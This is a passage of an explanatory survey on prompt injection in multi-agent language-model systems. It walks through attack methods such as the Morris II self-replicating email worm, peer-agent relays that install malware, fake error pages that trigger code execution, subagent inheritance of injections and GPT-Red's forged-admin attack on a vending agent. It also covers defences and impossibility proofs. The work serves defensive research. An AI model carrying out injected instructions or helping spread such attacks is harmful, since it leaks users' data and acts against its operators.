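# Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in prompt injection against multi-agent language model systems

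## How injections pass between agents and what counts as an advantage

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had written them. The term dates from 2022, when most targets were single chatbots. Companies have since connected models to email accounts, files and command lines so that the models can carry out whole tasks, and engineers call a model with such tools an agent. Several agents that exchange messages, or share files, memory or tools, form a multi-agent system. Agents in such a system read what other agents write, so an injection that succeeds against one agent can pass to the next. Whether this favours attackers or defenders depends partly on engineering and partly on what counts as an advantage.

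### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The operator's rules, the user's request, a page the agent has fetched and a note from another agent all enter the same sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form entry separately, so that the database engine can never run the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve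 the candidate, the model may obey it.

Developers use role tags to mark where the operator's text stops and the user's begins. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models also judge who is speaking by the style of the text, and that style can override the tag. They wrote passages in the style of a model's private reasoning, put them in the user's message, and measured how far the model's internal state registered the forgery as its own thinking. Over 626 attempts, attack success rose almost steadily with that measure. Rewriting the forged passages in a different style, with the same meaning, cut average success from 61% to 10%. Most of the attempts tried to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, but an injected email would exploit the same confusion.

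Four kinds of attack rely on feeding a model hostile text, and they differ in who attacks, when, and through what.

| Attack | Who attacks | When | Through what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the application | While it runs | Text typed into the application to displace the operator's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, who may have no access to the application | While it runs | A web page, email, file or tool result that the agent reads |
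| Jailbreak | Usually the user | While it runs | A prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can get material into the training data | Before release, with effects afterwards | Documents or examples that change how the trained model behaves |

Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", has long objected to people using it for jailbreaks. Injection is possible only when a developer has combined trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak needs only a model with safety training. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's and MITRE's, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, so a product sold as protection against "prompt injection" may cover either or both. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy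 of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat direct injection, indirect injection and poisoning as separate classes. Poisoning differs most from the others because the attacker may have finished months before anyone deploys the model. It can leave a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

Indirect prompt injection matters most between agents. Even if only one agent opens web pages, every agent downstream of it reads text that originated outside the system.

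### Shapes and routes

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) treats a multi-agent system as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow shows that one agent may send messages to another. In a chain, a reader passes its notes to a summariser, which passes a summary to a writer. In a star, a coordinator hands out tasks to workers and collects their results. A star with several layers of coordinators becomes a tree. In an open network, or mesh, agents can message many others directly. Software frameworks each have a preferred shape. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) lists a chain for MetaGPT, a tree for AutoGen and a star for CAMEL. It calls agents that handle outside material directly "edge agents".

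Edge agents are the easiest for an attacker to reach, but other agents often have the access the attacker wants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built a data theft attack that needed three agents. A reader agent opened a contaminated document and passed the injection to a database agent, which added private records to the message. A coding agent then wrote the program that sent the records to an outside address. Lee and Tiwari also compared two ways of passing instructions along chains of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents. In a plain relay, the hostile document told the first agent what to say to the second. A self-replicating injection also made each agent copy the injection into its own output. When agents saw only part of the message history, the relay rarely got beyond two agents, while the self-replicating injection kept spreading. Copying mattered less when every agent saw the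 whole history. In that setting, the relay even did slightly better at data theft in longer chains, probably because hijacked agents sometimes failed to copy the long instruction exactly.

Nobody has shown that one arrangement of agents is safest. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gave agents the same specialist roles in different arrangements. On BrowserART, a set of browser tasks, harmful outcomes occurred in 31% of cases for the star, 16% for the chain and 7% for the mesh, against 10% for a single agent. On the code-writing test RedCode-Gen, the chain was worst, at 42.5%, and the star best, at 17.5%. Both tests mainly measure whether a system carries out a harmful request, so they are only indirect evidence about injection, but the rankings differ enough to justify distrusting any ranking based on one benchmark.

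Splitting work among agents can also hinder an attacker. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* reports that two existing attacks succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts on single agents but in none on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. The paper then presents a new attack that plans its path through the system's structure. The two earlier attacks took no account of the other agents, so their failure may not carry over to attacks that do.

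Messages are the most visible route between agents, but injections can also spread through shared conversation history, saved memory and shared files. Agents in AutoGen's group chat all process one shared history, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an instruction planted there can reproduce as each agent reads it. The paper also describes systems that save an agent's conversation and learned preferences when a session ends and load them, with any hostile content, when the next begins. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) focuses on files that agents load automatically on a schedule, which let an injection disappear from the conversation and return later without the attacker doing anything.

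That paper also argues that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write, the reverse of the assumption in older models of data integrity. A conventional program can usually open a hostile text file safely because the contents do nothing until another program runs them, but a language model may follow the attacker's instructions as soon as it reads them.

Injections can also enter through installed extensions, often called skills. An extension gives the agent instructions written by a third party, who may be the attacker. *AgentWorm* (2026) combined several of these routes in one attack on a widely used agent platform. It used messages from many channels, unaudited skills, and configuration files that persist between sessions and carry the same authority as the operator's instructions.

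According to *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), the routes all involve message passing, shared trust and no check at the boundary between agents. Verifying the sender does little to help. Li and colleagues note that authentication can establish which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the sender may still be compromised.

### Morris II, the email worm of 2024

The best-known worked example is Morris II, a worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* in March 2024. They named it after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The example is now mostly of historical interest because the models it ran on have long since been replaced. Morris II targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Such an assistant keeps its owner's past correspondence in a searchable database, looks up the messages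 most relevant to the email at hand, and gives them to a language model as context for drafting a reply.

The hostile email had three working parts: a jailbreak to make the model compliant, an instruction to copy the whole text into the output, and a payload, the part that says what else the hijacked assistant should do. Write *G* for the model, *x* for the hostile prompt, *w* and *y* for harmless text around it, and ‖ for joining text together. The prompt replicates if

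*G*(*w* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*) → *p* ‖ *x*,

where *p* is whatever the payload asked for, such as a list of phone numbers. Because *x* comes out intact, the next model that reads the output is in the same position as the first. The attack then ran as follows.

1. The attacker emails a person who uses assistant A.
2. A stores the email in its database. A is now infected, although it has not yet done anything unusual on the worm's behalf.
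3. Some time later a colleague, who uses assistant B, writes to the same person.
4. A searches its database for relevant correspondence, and the hostile email is among the results.
5. A gives the results to the model and asks for a reply. The model writes one, adds private details from the other retrieved emails, and copies the hostile prompt into the draft.
6. The reply goes to the colleague, and B stores it. B will infect someone else when its own database next returns that message.

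Step 6 is one hop, in which the injection passes from an infected agent to another agent. Cohen and colleagues called this version passive because an infected assistant waits for incoming mail. They also built an active version, in which a prompt hidden in an image made the assistant forward the message as soon as it arrived. They described both as "zero-click" because the assistant processes incoming mail by itself, so nobody has to open an attachment. That description holds when the assistant also sends mail by itself. A person who reads the draft first would see a stray block of instructions and a list of other people's contact details.

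Each hop required the database to return the hostile email and the model to copy its prompt and carry out its payload. In the first tests, putting more emails in the context made the first more likely and the second less likely. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro always copied the prompt and carried out the payload, but the search returned the hostile email only 5–10% of the time, or about one new infection for every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30, the search returned it more often and the model still followed it in 40–80% of cases, giving one new infection for every two to five emails received. Beyond 35, the search nearly always returned it, but the model usually failed to reproduce the prompt. These tests used 50 emails belonging to one of the researchers.

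For a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues gave each of 20 employees in the public Enron archive a mailbox of 100 real emails and one hostile one. With 20 emails in the context, the worm replicated and leaked data in about a fifth of replies. The small mailboxes inflate that rate, because 20 emails picked at random from 101 would also include the hostile one about a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, they would include it once in 500 times. An attacker can improve on chance by writing about the target's usual topics. Prompts that opened with a paragraph on Enron were retrieved far more often than prompts that opened with a generic greeting.

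In the revision, the researchers also passed the worm through 20 mailboxes in a row, assuming that each search had found it. After the twentieth hop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the prompt and executed the payload nearly every time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64% of the time. The researchers ran everything on email software they had written themselves, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts the work as proof of feasibility, not as an outbreak on public email.

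In Morris II, the model wrote the text of each email, but the surrounding software set the address. The stolen details therefore went to the victim's own correspondents, which embarrassed the victim but didn't give the attacker the data.

### Four meanings of advantage

The worm got into those email assistants and spread well in small mailboxes, but the person who launched it received nothing, so whether the attacker had the advantage depends on what "advantage" means. Military and cyber strategists have the same problem defining "offence-defence balance". Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds the phrase used for expense, extent of damage, coercive influence and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. For injections between agents, four meanings cover most of the disagreement: whether some attack always exists,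 what resources attack and defence each require, whether an outbreak grows or dies out, and how much damage a successful attack does.

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. If so, attackers have a permanent advantage in the sense that every model will have some text that works against it. How long it takes to find that text is a separate question, and the usual measure, the attack success rate, can hide the answer. This rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. If a defence stops 99% of single emails, an attacker who sends 100 independent ones still has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

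Cost is where the strategists' definitions help. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, let *A* stand for what the attacker invests, *D* for what the defender invests, and *F*(*A*, *D*) for the success the attacker can then expect. Fix a level of success *S*\* that would satisfy the attacker. The balance is

*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*},

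the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker must spend to reach *S*\*. Suppose a company puts $100,000 into filters and an attacker needs $1,000 of computing time to get one email in ten past them. Then *R* is 100, and a larger number means an easier attack. The definition forces anyone who uses it to name the goal and the parties, and it makes the balance depend on *D*, so the ratio may move as defenders spend more. A defender who spends nothing loses by default, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes, however good the available defences are. Putting real numbers in is harder. Lohn cites cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

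Defences can inconvenience users as well as cost money. Cohen and colleagues built a guardrail against Morris II that compares each draft with the emails the model had just read, reasoning that a self-replicating prompt must appear in both. In their main test, it caught every copy and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. They had not tested it against an adaptive attack, one designed to beat that particular defence, so they presented it as a way to make the attacker work harder.

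How an injection spreads depends on the whole population of agents. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, which here is the average number of new agents that one infected agent infects when no others are infected yet. An outbreak tends to die out if that number stays below one. The success rate per email is not enough to determine it. At Morris II's rate of one in five, an assistant that writes to 50 uninfected assistants before anyone notices will infect about ten of them. One that writes to only two before its owner clears the database will infect 0.4 on average, so the worm tends to die out. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later conference version of the work, reports a reproduction figure, with each infected client compromising 20 new ones within one to three days. That figure also depends on how much mail people send and how soon they react.

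Measuring advantage by damage can give the opposite result from measuring it by existence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In one, an agent is researching apartments for a user, and a hostile listing causes the agent to recommend it. In the other, an agent is handling a user's overnight email, and a hostile message causes it to send out the user's bank statements. Suppose, with invented figures, that the apartment agent falls for every injection it meets. It isn't logged in to any account, and a person visits the apartment before signing, so each successful attack costs only a wasted afternoon, say $50. Suppose the email agent falls for one injection in 50, at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss per attempt is $50 for the apartment agent and $400 for the email agent. The apartment agent's owner is therefore in the stronger position on damage, even though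 attackers could hardly do better against that agent on existence. Requiring confirmation before a purchase limits damage in the same way, as does a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot change the host system.

With several agents, the calculation has to include everything the injected text can reach. Li and colleagues distinguish a channel's exposure (whether an attacker can get hostile text into it) from its criticality (what happens if hostile text goes through). In the data theft attack that Lee and Tiwari built, the agent that read the contaminated document needed neither database access nor the ability to run code. On its own, it would have looked about as harmless as the apartment agent, but the attack sent the records out through the coding agent two steps later.

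## The case that attackers have the advantage

People who believe attackers have the advantage argue that some injections will always succeed. They say that attackers can keep trying and that a network of agents gives them more places to try. They also point to proofs that a complete defence is impossible. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage from a successful injection.

### No boundary between instructions and data

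David C's warning that prompt injection may never be fixed came from a government agency with good reason to want a fix. Two weeks later, in December 2025, OpenAI, which sells agents, agreed. Its post about the agent in its web browser, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), likened prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

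David C describes prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone without special privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but a language model is "inherently confusable", in David C's phrase, so the same kind of fix isn't available. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't help much either, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

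Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument from the missing boundary into a theorem. They consider a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together and uses the same internal computation to decide whether to refuse, call a tool or save something to memory. Suppose an observer looks at one of the model's internal representations, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to guess which. The lowest achievable error rate is

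*P*\* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only if the overlap disappears completely. They add that no finite amount of training can confirm that a model will make the same decision for every possible encoding of the same message.

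At the model's input, the vectors for the operator's text and a stranger's text certainly overlap, because a word such as "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains but don't prove it. The assumption is plausible, but the overlap could be tiny. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that a model will never fail, but the failure rate could still be as low as one in a billion messages.

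Pessimists also compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, in which an attacker's data ends up running as code because a computer keeps both in the same memory. Engineers needed roughly three decades of layered defences to contain buffer overflows. That history supports the pessimists' view that a fix will take a long time, but it also shows that people can tolerate a structural flaw once enough other defences make it hard to exploit.

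The theorem explicitly leaves out separate software that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. David C recommends safeguards of this kind and endorses a simple rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do anyway, so an attacker who hijacked the model would gain little. The rule also makes assistants less useful, because many people want one that can read a stranger's email and then change the user's calendar. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

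### Unlimited attempts

An attacker doesn't need a reliable injection. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%, as in the earlier email example. With 300 attempts it is 95%. If a defender cuts *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 emails to reach the same 63%, but sending them costs almost nothing.

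Real attempts are rarely independent. If an assistant ignored an email the first time, it will probably ignore an identical copy. Or suppose that half of all assistants are immune to a family of attacks and the other half fall for 2% of attempts. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen assistant now have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because there is a 50% chance that the assistant is immune.

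Attackers who learn from failure succeed more often than the formula predicts. If an attacker starts at 1% and doubles the success rate after every 25 failures, the chance of success within 100 attempts is about 98%. OpenAI built an automated attacker that learns in roughly this way. This attacker, a language model, proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator, and gets back a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions. It then revises the injection and tries again. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, improves the attacker further. In one attack, a hostile email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

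OpenAI presents this tool as an advantage for the defender. The company can see its agent's full reasoning, which it hides from outsiders, so it hopes to find attacks first and train the agent against them. It had already shipped one such update but gave no success rates from before and after. Pant and colleagues are less hopeful about defences in general and note that many have been broken within weeks of publication.

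The better answer to the retry argument is that failures can give the attacker away. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need to hone their attacks. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *q* of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, that is about 9%, no matter how many attempts the attacker had planned. This result may not hold if an attacker comes back under another name after being blocked, or buys the same product and practises on their own copy, where failures alert nobody.

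### More ways in, and agents that trust their peers

A network of agents gives an attacker more chances to succeed. If ten agents read outside material and each has a 1% chance of falling for an injection, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. But that agent may have no useful access, so the attacker often needs several agents in a row to comply. If three successive agents each comply half the time, the attack succeeds only one time in eight. A network therefore favours the attacker most clearly if agents follow each other's instructions more readily than instructions from outside.

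In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, using three methods to try to get agents to install malware on a virtual machine. In the first, a person typed the request to an agent with command-line access. In the second, the researchers hid the request in a document, in tiny white text on a white background, and an agent retrieved the document while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it.

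A direct request to run malware worked on 17 of the 18 models, a request in a document worked on 15, and a request from another agent worked on all 18. Llama 4 resisted the first two attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document attack, but all three ran the malware when another agent asked.

These totals partly reflect retries. The researchers ran each of six prompts up to three times and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. The results are more mixed when we count how many prompts worked.

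| Model | Direct request | Poisoned document | Request from a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

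The models that best resisted direct attacks lost most of that resistance when the attack came through a peer agent. GPT-4o's resistance hardly changed, and DeepSeek-R1 was harder to exploit through a peer than directly.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer rules to other agents than to people. Their experiment does not fully isolate that cause, because the wording changed along with the sender. The original prompts used odd spelling, capital letters and urgent demands, whereas the first agent passed on only the bare command, which may have looked less like an attack. The second agent's instructions also said that other agents would ask it to carry out operations. Which explanation is right matters little to an attacker but a good deal to a defender, since training a model to distrust other agents would not help if the real problem is that the first agent removes the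 suspicious wording from the attacker's prompt.

The same researchers then gave three of the models a much weaker tool that only checks whether another computer responds. The direct request and the poisoned document still worked, because the agents passed the tool an extra command along with the computer's address. The peer attack failed because the second agent picked out the address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers swapped in a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three models.

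*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack on the coordination between agents. Agents report their progress, such as whether a page loaded or a file opened, and the system uses those reports to choose the next step. The researchers made a web page that looked like an error message and listed further steps supposedly needed to open the content. The browsing agent passed on the error, so the attacker's request now looked like another agent's genuine report of a technical problem. The system tried to work around the error, and an agent that could run code ran the attacker's file.

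They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT with up to four models from OpenAI and Google, using two versions of the user's request and three fake errors, and ran each variant ten times. Averaged over models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Success rates for individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. Systems running GPT-4o never executed the malicious code when a user openly asked for it, but they executed it in 58% to 90% of trials when they read the hostile page.

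Sometimes an attack succeeded even after an agent refused to carry it out. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it.

Three ordinary injection templates, by contrast, succeeded in at most 1% of trials. Triedman and colleagues take the gap as evidence of a new weakness in multi-agent systems. It is at least as good evidence that attackers need to tailor their work to the system, because the templates were generic and the fake errors targeted the way these frameworks recover from problems. The failure of older attacks on Magentic-One also suggested that tailoring is needed. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but agents are still useful in large part because they can recover from errors.

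When one agent creates another, the software may copy an injection into the new agent, without needing a model to reproduce it as Morris II does. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent whose main agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task. A long-lived subagent begins with a copy of its parent's conversation, so a hostile instruction in the main agent's conversation reaches every descendant created this way. The subagent can also fall back on its parent's login credentials and, by default, use nearly all the available tools.

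Cai and colleagues told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. They didn't mention the file to the subagent, but it read the file out when a message contained "popcorn". In other tests, one subagent set a disguised program to run at every login, and another shut down a sibling subagent's task when asked. Cai and colleagues also point out that cleaning the main agent's memory doesn't clean existing subagents, since they keep the older copy.

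They reproduced the problems with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework. But their tests give little evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because they assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent, turned on command-line access for the tests, and reported demonstrations without success rates. Full inheritance is also a design choice. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role, so it receives only what the parent selects. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would fix a subagent's tools when it is created and never grant more than its parent has. If that works, developers could block this kind of attack without solving prompt injection.

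### What the formal results prove

Several groups have proved that certain kinds of defence can never be complete. These proofs help attackers most when real defences satisfy their assumptions, and many real defences don't.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal with training. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

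P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Training can make α, the initial weight of the ill-behaved component, very small. But each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts a belief, and text typical of the ill-behaved component shifts them towards it. Let β be a lower bound on how strongly an average sentence of that kind tells the two apart. As long as α is above zero, there is a prompt of about

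(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved level.

For models in the Llama family, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. If better training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, that would add ln 1,000, or about 6.9, inside the bracket, and the attacker would need at most another sentence and a half. In their experiment, Llama 2 began behaving badly after roughly three sentences.

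The researchers wrote those sentences with a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave. An outsider may have nothing similar for a closed model, and the author of a hostile email controls only part of what an agent reads. Wolf and colleagues also show that a longer protective prompt from the operator forces the attacker to write proportionally more, so limiting the length of the attacker's text could help. Their theorem covers injection if obeying instructions found in an email counts as the bad behaviour. If training could remove that behaviour entirely, α would be zero and the theorem would no longer apply.

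In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved, and checked in the proof language Lean, that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't have three properties at once: leaving safe prompts unchanged, treating similar prompts similarly, and making every output safe. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and is safe if that score is below a threshold τ. A series of safe prompts can converge on a prompt whose score is exactly τ, which is therefore not safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, and because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the unsafe prompt unchanged too.

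A prompt that only just reaches the threshold is not a serious failure. To prove that clearly dangerous prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition, that danger rises faster near the threshold than the wrapper can reduce it. The theorem also does not cover filters that reject prompts outright, because such a filter can pass one prompt and block another that is almost identical, which breaks the rule that similar prompts must be treated similarly.

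Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cover filters that reject prompts. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The speed gap is realistic, because companies generally want filters to be faster and cheaper than the models they protect. The model's behavior is less realistic, since an ordinary email assistant has no particular reason to open cryptographic puzzles. The theorem establishes only that some model would behave this way, and Ball and colleagues accept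 that the one they construct may be contrived.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could judge text by its meaning. Rice's theorem rules out any general method of deciding what an arbitrary computer program will do, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Their second result does hold for messages of limited length. If a model can put its output into any reversible code, and the recipient may know how to decode it, then any harmless-looking message could be a harmful one in disguise. For example, a stolen customer list could be encoded as a soup recipe. A filter would therefore have to block all messages to be certain of stopping every harmful one.

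Models make mistakes with complicated codes, but a programming tool largely removes that difficulty. Attackers can also easily arrange a recipient, since an injection could tell one agent how to encode the customer list and another how to decode it. Glukhov and colleagues also describe building a forbidden result from permitted pieces, a tactic that attackers can spread across several agents. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring instead of relying on filters. If none of the agents that can see the customer list can send data outside the company, directly or through another agent, they can't leak the list however well they disguise it.

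## The case that training can make models resistant

The impossibility results don't show how often a model has to fail. Researchers who favour training hope to make failures rare enough that attacks aren't worth the effort, and they made fast progress in 2026. But most of the best results come from tests against attacks that the defenders generated themselves, so the case for training depends heavily on whether the resistance holds against other attackers.

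### Training against an attacker that learns

In adversarial training, developers expose a model to attacks and reward it for resisting them. They want it to learn an order of authority, often called the instruction hierarchy, in which the operator outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. If the attacks come from a fixed collection, the model may learn to recognise those attacks without learning the hierarchy.

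Self-play replaces the collection of attacks with a second model that learns to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built an attacker this way.

1. The training software chooses a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and a defender model to do it.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key.
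3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did, and revises the draft. It can do this many times before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any injection that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected injection earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the final injection partway through its task. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the task.
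6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models towards the behaviour that earned rewards.

The defender has to finish the task, since otherwise it could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), that the training left the defender's general capabilities intact and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

Early in training, the attacker wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it began to forge passages that looked like the defender's own reasoning, which exploited the same confusion about who is speaking that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell had measured. Attack success dipped each time the defenders learned to resist a trick, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack when it faced a single defender, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against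 many at once. It then learned to probe each model for its weaknesses. In smaller experiments, defenders became more resistant when their attacker kept learning than when it stayed fixed.

The full version, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI gave GPT-Red about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models.

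### What GPT-Red broke, and what it helped to fix

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public injection competition and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Practice on the target explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could try drafts on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

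GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chatted with customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red got a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, where its failed attempts couldn't reveal the attack. It then sent the real agent a message with metadata forged to make it appear to come from a trusted administrator. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

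OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Forged reasoning had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

However, agents that read each other's messages mostly face indirect injections, and Sol was much weaker against those. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks had an average success rate of 3.77%, citing an August update to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. That is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks.

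Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the resistance extended beyond the training material. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back several sets of tasks and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It had never seen any of these attacks, so it had clearly learned something general, but in the worst case it still failed on nearly half. The failure rates overstate how often an ordinary injection would succeed, because many of the attacks were chosen for their strength and scoring errors made a perfect result impossible on some tests, but they are still a better guide to an unfamiliar attack than 0.05%.

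When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted every one. This perfect score is probably the least informative result, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat GPT-5.6.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

Suppose a defence blocks 99 of 100 known injections, and its developers report an attack success rate of 1%. That rate applies to an attacker who picks injections at random. An attacker who finds the one that works can send it every time, and their success rate may be close to 100%.

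Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how large the difference can be. They took 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of which had reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks from feedback on earlier ones.
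- Search methods keep the most promising attacks and ask a language model to vary them, much as a breeder selects plants.
- Human testers, more than 500 of them, competed online to break the defences by hand.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds an optimised warning | Over 95% |
| Training on existing attacks | Shows the model attacks prepared in advance | 96% to 100% |
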